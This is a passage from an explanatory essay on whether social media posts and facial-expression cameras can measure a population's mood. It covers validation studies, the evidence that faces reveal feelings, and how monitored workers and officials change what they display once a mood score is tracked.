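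Trained models avoid this problem by learning how words relate to wellbeing, but they may partly be measuring prosperity instead of feelings. "Taxes" and "mortgages" sound gloomy, yet people mention them more in prosperous counties, so the models learn to treat them as signs of wellbeing. The income and education index alone correlated at 0.59 with life satisfaction, not far below the best language model. Controlling for income and education made most of the language correlations much weaker, although some trained models still explained a little more of the variation in happiness. Such a model could help estimate wellbeing in a county too small to survey. It is less convincing as a way to track mood, because everyone in the county could feel much worse for a month and still mention mortgages just as often.

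### Twenty days in Austria

In *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions*, Pellert, Metzler and colleagues (2021) tested whether the emotion expressed in a single community's posts rises and falls with its mood. From 11 to 30 November 2020, a one-question survey shown with the Austrian newspaper Der Standard's online articles asked readers whether they had a positive or negative feeling about the previous day, and collected 268,128 answers. The researchers scored several hundred thousand posts from the newspaper's forum by averaging the results of LIWC's German version and a neural network called German Sentiment.

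The text score correlated at 0.93 with the daily share of readers who reported a good or somewhat good day, and explained about 85% of the variance in that share. It also explained 70% of the variance in day-to-day changes, which is a harder test because two series can correlate highly just by drifting in the same direction.

The researchers repeated the analysis with more than half a million tweets from Austria, following a plan they had publicly registered beforehand. Twitter sentiment correlated at 0.63 with the newspaper's survey (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.84). The correlation rose to 0.90 when they added accounts with large followings and shifted the tweets by a day, reasoning that news takes longer to reach Twitter's wider audience. That reasoning is plausible, but neither change was in the registered plan, so 0.63 is the safer figure.

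This was a fairly easy test. Austria was in lockdown during a second wave of COVID-19, and there had been a terrorist attack in Vienna at the start of the month, so there was plenty of reason for people's mood to change. The survey respondents and the forum posters read the same newspaper. The researchers had already removed "love", "good" and "LOL" from their word list. The test also covered only 20 days, and effectively fewer, because each day's text score was a three-day average, so neighbouring scores shared much of their data.

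A word list that tracks mood in one place may not do so in another. In the newspaper's forum, LIWC's negative list had almost no correlation with mood (0.03), although in the American counties negative words were more dependable than positive ones. Pellert and colleagues suspect that Austrians often complain in dialect, which the dictionary doesn't cover. A city adopting this method would have to run its own survey to find out whether the positive or the negative words track mood there.

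### Why posts can track a nation but misrank its towns

The American and Austrian results fit together if a text score contains two kinds of error. Roughly speaking,

score = mood + local habit + noise

Local habit includes slang, dialect, how freely people complain in public and who uses the platform in that place. Noise is whatever varies from one post to the next, like a sarcastic remark or a quoted song lyric. Averaging thousands of posts removes most of the noise but none of the local habit. Comparing a town's average with its own average on another day cancels out local habit, as long as the habit hasn't changed, but a comparison between two towns still includes the differences in their habits.

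Suppose that 80% of people in one town and 70% in another are having a good day. A word list that counts "lol" as positive classifies 35% of posts in the first town as positive and 45% in the second, where people write "lol" more often. Then bad news arrives, and the share of positive posts falls by five points in each town. The word list correctly registers the fall in mood in both towns, but it wrongly ranks the second town as happier both before and after the news.

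Individuals' feelings are even harder to measure, because most people don't post enough for the noise to average out, and people express themselves differently. Jaidka and colleagues also studied 2,321 Facebook users who had answered the same questions as Gallup's respondents. Their use of LIWC's positive words correlated at just 0.04 with their wellbeing, and even the trained models' estimates correlated below 0.25. Kross and colleagues likewise found that emotion words in young adults' Facebook posts did not predict their feelings. A score that tracks national mood well may still be nearly useless for deciding which resident needs a counsellor's visit.

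A mood loop mostly compares this week's reading with last week's, and posts are most reliable for that kind of comparison, though local habits do change over months and years. Officials usually compare places with each other too, and posts are least reliable for that. A city would have this problem if it ranked its districts by the mood of their posts, as Dubai ranks its agencies by button presses.

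### The Human Flourishing Geographic Index

Newer indices use large language models, which handle slang and context better than word lists do. The most ambitious is probably the Human Flourishing Geographic Index, based on about 10 billion tweets with known locations. Its developers fine-tuned a language model to classify tweets on many dimensions, including happiness, life satisfaction, depression, pain and belief in God. Each place gets a score between −1 and 1 on each dimension.

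Keeping the dimensions separate matters in practice. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (Iacus and Porro, 2025) used 2.6 billion of the American tweets and found that life satisfaction rose from urban to rural counties while happiness fell. An official trying to help the least happy places would therefore choose different counties from one trying to help the least satisfied. Expressed happiness also dropped sharply in 2020–2022, while life satisfaction moved less. This would be expected during a pandemic if tweets respond mainly to recent events, and it is consistent with the Austrian results.

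The choice of software also affects the results, even with similar data. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) found that a separate sentiment index, also built from tweets, explained only about 40% of the variance in its happiness score.

Iacus, Porro and Qi published the broadest check against surveys, *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being*, in November 2026. They matched the index by country and year with the World Values Survey and, for physical health, the European Social Survey. Within each domain, they combined several tweet indicators into a single factor that represents what the indicators have in common, and did the same for the survey questions. They then estimated the correlation between the two factors, once with each country's results averaged across years and once with each year kept separate.

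| Domain | Survey | Countries | r, country averages (95% interval) | r, separate years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental and subjective wellbeing | World Values Survey | 30 | 0.25 (−0.08 to 0.58) | 0.25 (−0.02 to 0.53) |
| Spiritual and religious expression | World Values Survey | 30 | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.77) | 0.55 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Physical health problems | European Social Survey | 32 | 0.50 (0.09 to 0.91) | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.45) |

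The result for mental and subjective wellbeing, which matters most for a mood index, is weak. Both intervals include zero, and leaving out one country at a time gave estimates for country averages ranging from 0.19 to 0.41. The result for religion was much stronger, perhaps because people are more likely to say outright that they believe in God than that they are dissatisfied.

Iacus and colleagues suggest that the wellbeing correlation is low partly because the two factors cover different things. The tweet factor includes inner peace, depression and anxiety, while the survey factor includes people's sense of control over their lives. This difference probably explains only a little of the low correlation, because both factors include happiness and life satisfaction, and the tweet indicators were so closely related that removing some of them would hardly change the tweet factor. Multiplying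 out the model's estimates gives a correlation of only about 0.23 between life satisfaction in tweets and life satisfaction in the survey.

The five tweet indicators agreed well with one another, but they all come from the same archive and the same kind of classifier. They could agree just as well if they were measuring how cheerfully people write rather than how they feel.

Iacus and colleagues distinguish what people express in public from how common an experience is, and say the index measures "expressed discourse". A country may have few tweets about depression because few people there are depressed, or because people don't talk about it. Surveys also have problems, including cultural differences in how people use answer scales, so the low correlation may not be entirely due to the tweets. Iacus and colleagues recommend treating the index and surveys as complementary. Researchers can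 easily do that, but a government that sets a target for the index is targeting what people express.

### Who posts and who falls silent

These measures all leave out people who don't post. In a representative Austrian survey that Pellert and colleagues used to describe their sample, about 18% of respondents had a Twitter account and 7% had an account with Der Standard. Both groups were more often male, young and highly educated. The Flourishing Index can only use tweets with a location, which come disproportionately from cities.

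The people who do post don't count equally either. The Hedonometer gives each tweet the same weight, so someone who tweets 50 times a day has 50 times the influence of someone who tweets once a day. It also counts tweets from news organisations and automated accounts.

Researchers can correct for some of this by giving more weight to groups that post less. Jaidka and colleagues adjusted both the tweets and the survey for age, gender, income and education, and the correlations changed by no more than 0.10. An unrepresentative mix of users was therefore not the main reason the word lists failed.

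Reweighting only works if the people in a group who post feel roughly the same as those who don't. When a 30-year-old stops posting because she is depressed, reweighting uses the 30-year-olds who still post to represent her. The Austrian study is somewhat reassuring because the newspaper showed its survey to all its readers, with or without a forum account, and the posts still tracked their answers. But the study lasted less than three weeks, which is too short for many people to stop posting.

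Over longer periods, social media posts seem to diverge from how the population feels. *How AI Is Changing Social Media in 2026* cites figures from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, showing that 49% of adult social media users in the UK actively post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. These figures are second-hand, but a fall of that size could raise a mood index if the people who stopped posting were gloomier than those who continued.

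### Posts written by AI

AI writes a growing share of the posts that remain. Pangram, which makes AI-detection tools, estimated the share of posts on five platforms that were fully AI-generated between April and June 2026. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that the share among posts of 50 to 250 words was 30% on LinkedIn, 9% on X and 3% on Reddit. Among longer posts, it was 41%, 29% and 13%. *As social networks fill up with AI slop* quotes the company as saying that the average across everything it scanned was 13.8%.

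These figures come from roughly a million posts that users of Pangram's browser extension scrolled past after agreeing to share their data, according to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam*. People who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds. The figures also cover only posts of at least 50 words, and most of the tweets in the studies above were shorter than that, since Twitter's original limit was 140 characters. Detectors are less reliable on text that short, so the AI-written share of the posts most relevant to a mood index is largely unknown.

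Researchers have detected less machine-written text on Reddit. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) analysed 51 of its larger communities from 2022 to 2024 and found only a marginal amount overall. The highest share was about 8% of comments, in a forum for teenagers in one month, and the share was minimal in forums about suicide and mental health. To avoid false alarms, the study counted only long texts that the detector was almost certain about, so the true share was probably higher. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts from 2024–25 got nearly the same detector scores as posts from 2021–22, but its detector did not reliably catch machine-written comments.

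Estimates of how much of the web is written with AI differ a lot. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, and on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 24% of pages in all languages a month later. Both teams used the same detector, but Visokay and colleagues added a second one for English pages and corrected for the errors of both. They also found that the share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024, and by 8.1 a year since then. Both studies measured webpages rather than social media posts, but the share of posts written with AI is unlikely to be falling.

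It is less clear which way AI-written posts would push a mood index. La Cava and colleagues found that machine-written comments on Reddit conveyed more warmth and praise than human ones, which a sentiment classifier would probably score as positive. But in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts and found that AI-assisted posts were very slightly less positive than the same authors' other posts.

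AI may have more effect on whose mood gets counted. LinkedIn authors who increased their use of AI then posted 10.7% more often, while those whose use barely changed posted 5.7% less. Authors who cut back on AI also posted more, by 4.5%, so AI may not have caused all of the first group's increase. Still, if AI tools make posting easier, the people who use them most will have more influence on any index that counts posts.

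All the scoring methods depend on a connection between what people feel and the words they choose. That connection is weaker when AI writes the post, though the post can still express something its author feels. The validation studies can't show how much weaker the connection is, because their tweets and forum posts date from 2009 to 2023, mostly before AI-written posts were common.

### Nobody was trying to move the scores

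Like other validation studies, these also have the basic limitation that nobody was yet trying to change the scores. Researchers calculated the American county scores years after people wrote the tweets, and nobody had set a daily mood target for the Der Standard readers who were arguing about the news.

The model trained on county surveys can treat talk of mortgages as a sign of a satisfied county because, for now, the people who tweet about mortgages are mostly homeowners. If a county ran a publicity campaign that got everyone tweeting about mortgages, its score would probably go up. The correlation of up to 0.64, measured before the campaign, would then no longer show how well the score reflected residents' feelings.

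## What can a camera tell about feeling from faces?

A camera can usually detect a smile, but a smile is weak evidence that the person is happy. Averaging over many faces makes the evidence stronger, provided that nothing besides happiness has changed how readily people smile. A system that acts to raise the average is likely to make people smile more readily for reasons other than happiness.

### From an image to a happiness score

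The software finds the faces in an image and then measures each one. Many researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a catalogue that gives each visible muscle movement a number. Movement 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and movement 6 raises the cheeks. FACS doesn't assign emotions to these movements.

A classifier trained on labelled faces gives each new face a score or a label such as "happy". Newer software can skip measuring muscle movements. An operator gives an image of the face to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, and asks whether the face expresses joy. Finally, the system averages the scores of all the faces it has scored.

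The labels used to train a facial expression model usually record what other people thought a face expressed. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) describes how a team at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, trained one such model. Annotators watched video clips and chose from 28 kinds of expression. The team gave them no training, definitions or examples, because it wanted to know how an average person would perceive each face.

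A model trained on onlookers' labels predicts what an onlooker would say. If onlookers take a polite smile for a happy one, the model will learn to do the same, and its answer will count as correct when tested against other onlookers' labels. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020) point out in *The emotion–facial expression link* that several developers of automatic emotion-recognition tools have taken the link between feeling and face for granted, although psychologists still dispute how strong it is.

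### How often a feeling shows on the face

The best-known sceptical review is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019). It examines the common belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a recognisable face, and distinguishes two requirements for reading feelings from faces. The expression must be reliable, meaning that people who feel the emotion usually make the face, and specific, meaning that people who make the face usually feel the emotion. A mood camera depends especially on specificity, because it has to infer the feeling from the face.

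The evidence on reliability comes largely from meta-analyses by the psychologists Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who pooled experiments that provoked an emotion and recorded people's facial movements. Barrett and colleagues cite a version covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. The predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, and between 11% and 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression averaged 0.31.

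The later version, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), gives similar results. The average rate was 13% for complete expressions alone and 23% with partial ones included, and the correlation for intensity was 0.30. Disgust showed on the face most reliably and surprise least.

*Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which people watched the scene from *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. None of the 11 viewers who reported surprise made the textbook surprised face, and only one of the 14 who reported disgust made the disgusted one. Both viewers who reported fear did look afraid.

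Specificity is harder to summarise because most studies don't report how often a face appears without its emotion. The examples that do exist count against using smiles to measure happiness. In one experiment, people smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one. Barrett and colleagues also describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. The researchers looked for the Duchenne smile, which combines movements 6 and 12 and is reputed to be the sign of genuine happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners produced one in the first study, all during a social interaction, and 25 of 119 did in the second. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

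Barrett and colleagues conclude that the predicted expressions are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them. They think faces carry meaning, but the meaning of a scowl or a smile depends heavily on the person and the situation, and a camera at a ticket barrier has little information about either.

### The case that faces are informative

One group of critics accepted the meta-analysis but rejected its conclusion. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argues that the link is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. It adds that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out studies that would have made the link look stronger, including some that compared each person with themselves and some that measured amusement.

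The two readings are compatible. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence that emotions affect faces, which is what a theory of emotion needs. But faces are a poor way to measure someone's feelings, because a correlation of that size accounts for only 9% of the variation.

Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues made a different objection in *Mapping the Passions*. They argued that a model of six emotions, each with one standard face, is crude, and that its failure doesn't show how much faces can reveal. People also have a recognisable smile of embarrassment, for example, and expressions that blend several emotions. A fair test would measure many expressions and many feelings, and use the data to find which go together.

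*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) took this approach with machine learning. According to Cowen and Prasad, the researchers ran the Google model on six million public videos from 144 countries and used other software to identify each video's subject. Faces that people associate with awe, amusement and triumph were more common in videos of fireworks, practical jokes and sport, respectively. About 70% of the links between expressions and contexts were shared across 12 regions of the world. To check that the context software wasn't just reacting to the faces, the researchers repeated the analysis on half of the videos, using only titles and descriptions to identify the context.

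This is good evidence that expressions vary with context in regular ways. But nobody asked the people in the videos what they felt. A miserable wedding guest who smiles for the camera would strengthen the link between weddings and smiles as much as a happy guest would. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* has the same limit. It found that expressions for 12 concepts, including joy, anger and sadness, had matching meanings in all six countries studied, but that agreement is about how people interpret faces.

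### What both sides accept

The two camps agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. Keltner and Daniel Cordaro have written that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of muscle movements and every experience of an emotion. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, they also accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review of research methods, describes general agreement that the link between facial expressions and emotions exists but is weak and variable.

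Researchers still disagree about the variation. Cowen and Keltner think much of it is regular, and expect better models and more data to make faces more informative. Barrett and colleagues expect the meaning of a face to keep depending on details that no camera records.

Happiness may be one of the easier emotions to read from a face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 kinds of emotion. The actors' faces varied for most of them, and only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. But actors need viewers to recognise the feelings they portray, so their expressions may be easier to read than those of people who aren't performing.

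Strong feelings also seem to show more. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* followed tennis players through competitive matches. Within each player, the intensity of felt and expressed emotion correlated at 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones, about twice the meta-analytic average. Most people who walk past a public camera are probably feeling something milder, so their faces may show less of what they feel.

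### How accurate the software is

Before 2025, studies usually found that software did well on posed faces in good light and worse on other faces. Barrett and colleagues report that automatic FACS coding agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed laboratory images, and about 99% of the time when the training and test images came from the same database. A 2017 competition tested 38 algorithms on everyday images. Accuracy fell below 83%, and a stricter score that penalises both missed movements and false alarms fell below 0.65 out of 1. These tests covered only the detection of facial movements, such as a raised lip corner, so a system could detect every movement and still be wrong about how people felt.

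Vision-language models are now good at judging expressions, at least when questioned in the right way. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven of them on 2,500 portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

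On the five emotions that the experts agreed about most, agreement between two experts was 0.468. The models averaged 0.425 when they wrote their ratings. Hallmen and colleagues then asked one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability that the model assigned to "yes". The average rose to 0.553, and every model agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so leading models can probably do at least as well.

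Changing only the prompt could greatly change a model's score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 when the prompt demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.432 when it gave worked examples and set no number. Rewording a prompt can therefore also shift a mood index when nobody's mood has changed.

The experts often disagreed. For one portrait, one expert rated relief at the maximum of 7, another gave it 3 and the other two saw none. Across all 40 emotions, their agreement averaged only 0.202. A more basic limit is that an image generator made the portraits, so no one in them felt anything. Hallmen and colleagues state that the ratings record how observers perceive an expression, and a better score on this benchmark means only that a model agrees more closely with observers. On real photographs of posed expressions, the new questioning method improved results only slightly, and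 not for every model.

Few recent studies test emotion recognition against what people say they feel, and the closest one used speech and text instead of faces. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) compared the predictions of models trained on observers' labels with speakers' own reports. On a measure that reaches 1 only when predictions match the reports exactly, the models scored about 0 for how activated or calm the speakers felt and about 0.3 for how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. The second score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the material was personally significant to the speaker. If faces work in the same way, which seems likely given the tennis study, a camera will do worst in ordinary moments like queuing to renew a driving licence.

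### Different groups of people

Cowen and Prasad report that their model performed consistently across all the demographic groups in a test set, which is somewhat reassuring. But the test covered only the 16 expressions the model recognised best, and it compared the model's output with observers' labels. If observers tend to see anger in one group's resting faces, a model with the same tendency would pass.

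People also differ in how their faces show feeling. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* notes that people in Western societies commonly associate broad smiles with competence and intelligence, while those in Eastern cultures may associate them with naivety or mistrust. Someone who learned to smile sparingly will get a lower happiness score than an equally happy person who grew up among broad smilers. Software can add to the problem by relying on one conspicuous feature. *Reading Smiles* (2025) discusses visible teeth as one such cue, and a model that relied on them would undercount closed-mouth smiles.

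The largest measured difference comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), which did ask people what they felt. Participants recorded their own faces by webcam, giving 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos. The researchers trained a model to predict the feelings that Americans reported from American faces, then applied it to Japanese faces. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.01 with the feelings that Japanese viewers reported, so it was useless for Japanese faces.

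The main cause was a difference in intensity. Expressions of joy, amusement, disgust and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. Adjusting each country's expressions to have the same average and spread raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.67. The size of the intensity gap is uncertain because the Japanese sample had only 61 people, each of whom watched hundreds of videos, but the adjustment clearly improved the correlation.

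Adjusting the scores so that both countries have the same average limits their use as a mood index. The adjusted scores can show which videos cheered Japanese viewers up, but not whether Japanese viewers were happier overall than American ones. Social media posts have the same weakness when they track a nation's mood well but rank its towns badly.

### Whether a crowd makes up for a weak sensor

Averaging removes much of the random error in readings of faces, as it does with posts. In the webcam study, a single American viewer's face predicted the average feeling about a video with a correlation of 0.26, and a single Japanese viewer's with 0.14. The researchers estimated that with enough viewers the correlations would reach 0.70 for Americans and 0.80 for Japanese.

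Their formula shows how quickly averaging helps. Let v be the share of the variation in a country's average facial response that one viewer's face captures. Then N viewers capture

N × v ÷ (1 − v + N × v)

For the United States v was 14.5%, and for Japan it was 3.1%.

| Viewers averaged | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 63% | 24% |
| 100 | 94% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% |

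A camera in a busy station could collect 1,000 faces in minutes, so individual quirks would hardly matter. But the correlation in the United States rises no higher than 0.70 however many people watch, which leaves about half of the variation in average feeling unexplained.

The camera also had an easier task in the study than it would have in a station. Everyone in each average was reacting to the same video, and the videos, which ranged from laughing babies to decaying carcasses, differed far more than one ordinary day does from the next. The researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in the pilot had suppressed their reactions. They also fitted each country's model to that country's own reports of feeling, which a city that buys ready-made software probably hasn't done. Some of the researchers worked at Hume AI, which sells a facial-expression model,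 although the poor results for single faces are unlikely to help sell it.

As with posts, averaging does nothing about an error that everyone shares. Suppose a city knows from a survey that contented people smile at its cameras 50% of the time and everyone else smiles 30% of the time. If c is the share of people who are contented, then

smile rate = 30% + 20% × c

The city can reverse this calculation to estimate contentment from smiles. A smile rate of 42% is 12 points above 30%, and 12 ÷ 20 is 0.6, which gives an estimate of 60% of people contented.

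The same figures show that one smile reveals little. Of 100 people, 60 are contented, and 30 of them smile, as do 12 of the other 40. About 71% of the people who smile are contented, compared with 60% of the whole group. Of the 58 who don't smile, 30 are contented, so a straight face doesn't show that someone is discontented.

Suppose the city trains its clerks to greet people more warmly, which raises everyone's smile rate by 10 percentage points without changing their contentment. The overall smile rate rises to 52%, and the formula gives (52 − 30) ÷ 20, or 110% contented.

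An estimate of 110% is clearly wrong, but a smaller error would be harder to spot. If the greetings added only four points to the smile rate, the estimate would rise from 60% to 80%, which could pass for a large improvement in contentment. Each extra point of smiling adds five points to the estimate because the two groups' smile rates are only 20 points apart. The weaker the link between feeling and smiling, the more the formula magnifies any change in smiling habits.

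The next table compares the two kinds of error. The middle column gives the range that would contain the estimate 95% of the time if chance were the only source of error and people smiled independently of one another.

| Faces counted | Error from chance | Error from warmer greetings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±48 points | +50 points |
| 1,000 | ±15 points | +50 points |
| 10,000 | ±5 points | +50 points |
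| 100,000 | ±1.5 points | +50 points |

Screening more people reduces random error but not bias, so it can make a city more confident in a wrong answer. Dubai's service-centre cameras screened enough customers to make chance a minor worry, but the results would still be misleading if the centres changed how much customers smiled regardless of how they felt.

### MIT's Mood Meter

Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built an early crowd smile counter, the Mood Meter, and ran it at four busy places on campus for ten weeks in 2011. *Mood Meter* (Hernandez, Hoque and colleagues, 2012) describes how software found the faces in each camera image and rated each smile from 0 to 100%. A large display showed passers-by their own image with a green smiley over every smiling face and a yellow neutral one over the rest. Two people with ratings of 70% and 80% produced a "smile-barometer"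 reading of 75%, and when the reading passed 50%, everyone in view got a cartoon bow tie.

The readings followed campus life quite well. Smiles were stronger at weekends, weakest on the working days before the doctoral thesis deadline and the last day of classes, and strongest on the day after graduation. But the researchers didn't ask passers-by how they felt, so they couldn't check the readings against people's feelings.

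Other explanations are easy to find. In a survey after the exhibition, most respondents said they were more inclined to interact with the meter when they had free time and were in a good mood. A stressed student who hurried past with head down might not have been counted. The averaging also gave each moment with a visible face the same weight, however many people were there, so a couple of students playing with the display at midnight could count as much as a crowded corridor at noon. Smile readings were fairly high late at night, when few people passed.

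The software made mistakes too. On a test set of 178 posed images, it found all 29 happy faces but also marked about 13 others as happy, so only 69% of the faces it marked as happy were. On campus it detected a dog's face, and the owners then tried to get the dog to register as smiling. Students from one of two rival departments hung printed smiling faces in front of their camera to get the highest reading on campus. The researchers noticed and excluded those periods, but a system that ran without anyone looking at the images would have recorded the department as very happy.

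Hernandez and colleagues wrote that "mood" technically means a longer-lasting state than a snapshot of smiles can show, and that they had wanted to call the project "smile meter", but the arts festival that sponsored it preferred "mood". The student newspaper The Tech (2011) reported that the meter counted every expression that wasn't happy as neutral. Its inventors could have included sadness, but they wanted to "cheer up the whole mood of MIT".

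The Mood Meter was therefore encouraging the smiles it measured. Nearly 80% of the survey respondents who answered the question rated it highly for making them smile, and about three-quarters of those it made smile said it briefly improved their mood. One respondent found it annoying to feel "supposed to act happy for it", which "pushed me toward being less happy". That person could have produced a high reading while feeling worse.

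### What a perfect smile reader would reward

The scientific dispute matters a great deal to anyone who wants to observe a crowd. If Cowen and Keltner are right, average expressions already contain a lot of information about average feelings, and better models will extract more of it. The dispute matters less once a system chooses actions by their effect on the score, because researchers measured these correlations, like those for posts, when nobody was trying to raise the score. The judo winners smiled when they had an audience, so a system rewarded for smiles could learn to provide an audience.

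The imaginary city now has a camera that detects smiles without error, and its managers can make only one improvement. Shorter queues would make another 10% of customers contented, which would raise the smile rate from 42% to 44%. Warmer greetings would raise it to 52% but leave contentment unchanged. A system that maximises smiles will choose the greetings, as will a manager whose bonus depends on the smile rate.

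Some customers may well enjoy the greetings, as many people at MIT enjoyed the bow ties, and then part of the rise would be real. The camera couldn't show how large that part was, so the city would have to ask people again how they felt. Making every customer contented would raise the smile rate only to 50%, which is lower than the rate with the greetings.

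## How do people and officials behave once mood is being scored?

People who know that a score can affect them change the feelings and opinions they express. Employees smile for the software that scores them, citizens of authoritarian states conceal their discontent, and customers give good ratings to work they thought was poor. Officials who are held responsible for the score have their own reasons to improve it, and more ways to do so. Researchers have mostly studied these reactions in workplaces, political surveys and online marketplaces, so the evidence that people react is much stronger than the evidence on how far their reactions would distort a whole city's mood index.

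### Emotion monitoring at work

Some employers already score how their staff sound or look. According to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*, the insurer MetLife has for years used software to track the energy, pace and tone of call-centre agents' voices. If an agent sounds tired, a coffee cup appears on the screen as a reminder to perk up. Companies can also buy Aware, an add-on for the messaging service Slack that monitors staff chats for "sentiment and toxicity", and MorphCast, which analyses faces in video meetings.

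*Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) describes a trial in 500 American restaurants of headsets that can track when employees say words like "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. Tech Brew's article describes this as rating workers' friendliness, but Burger King told Durbin that it was a coaching tool and "not about scoring individuals". Either way, employees can say these words more often without being any friendlier.

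Patents are weaker evidence, since they show only what a company has considered. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta among the companies interested in data on how people feel at work. One Microsoft filing describes meeting rooms full of sensors that monitor the participants, but the BBC's *Microsoft files patent to record and score meetings on body language* notes that companies don't always use what they patent. Prototypes can also fail. One that the office company WeWork tried gave a high score to an uncomfortable smile, and it never caught on.

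*Emotion AI at Work* (Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what this monitoring does to people. It draws on interviews with 15 American workers in 2021. Six knew that their employers used software to infer their emotions. The other nine imagined that their employers had added it to existing monitoring, such as security cameras.

A customer service representative said that when software judged her not "perky enough", she got a whispered prompt to smile more. A teacher, whose employer analysed her face and voice during remote lessons, learned to control her expressions and lower her tone so that the software wouldn't register stress. She also wanted to hide her disagreement with an automated lesson plan. Her employer had warned teachers that they might not be rehired if they didn't express themselves "the right way". The monitoring gave her a reason to conceal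 criticism that a school trying to improve its lessons would presumably want to hear.

A healthcare aide described how software had detected a colleague's low mood. The colleague felt forced to explain that she was pregnant, and the employer eventually told her to improve or quit. She tried to seem more positive, but in the end she left. If the employer averaged its staff's readings, her departure probably raised the average.

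Workers may move their complaints to places where nobody is recording. A call-centre employee told Roemmich and colleagues that everyone complained about the webcam monitoring, but only face to face.

These are six people's accounts of their own jobs, and several of them dealt with customers, so their employers may have cared more than most about cheerfulness. Roemmich's team recruited people who were aware of workplace monitoring in general, so it is less likely that only opponents of emotion tracking volunteered. But the interviews don't show how common these reactions are, and nobody compared the software's readings with what the workers felt.

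The teacher was surface acting, which means displaying an emotion one does not feel, usually because a job requires it. Waiters and flight attendants did this long before software monitored mood. Meta-analyses have found that employees who do more surface acting tend to report more emotional exhaustion. Most of the underlying studies are correlational, and some of the link may run the other way, because exhausted employees have more to hide. But if surface acting causes even part of the exhaustion, a system that rewards cheerful voices can raise its score by getting people to act cheerful, which wears them out. The customer service representative said that the monitoring drained her, and the call-centre employee said it took energy people could have spent on their work.

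Workers who haven't experienced emotion monitoring expect much the same. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues found that people expected either to conform, by managing the emotions they displayed, or to refuse, for example by quitting. *Emotion AI will not fix workplace*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that a third of respondents to hypothetical scenarios saw no benefit to themselves. Others worried that trying to get favourable readings would leave them anxious and distracted. One participant with several health conditions, whom the school quotes elsewhere, expected that knowing they were being analysed "would ironically have a negative effect on my mental health". People often misjudge how they would react to something new, so these answers are weaker evidence than the six accounts from monitored workers.

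The effort of looking cheerful is unlikely to fall equally on all employees. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* mentions a study by Lauren Rhue in which emotion-recognition software rated Black basketball players as angrier than their white teammates, in some cases even when they were smiling. An employee whom the software misreads this way has to try harder to look cheerful than a colleague does to get the same score.

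The psychologist Cornelius König reviewed the research on employee monitoring in 2025 and found little evidence that electronic surveillance improves performance, according to Scientific American. Employers might have accepted some strain among staff in return for better work. The review covered every kind of electronic monitoring, so it may not settle the question for emotion software.

### How researchers estimate hidden opinions

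Citizens who criticise an authoritarian government can face prison, a more serious risk than the job loss a gloomy employee faces. Many people in that position publicly state views or feelings that differ from their private ones because of social or political pressure, which is called preference falsification. Researchers have trouble detecting it because people who lie to their neighbours will probably lie to pollsters too.

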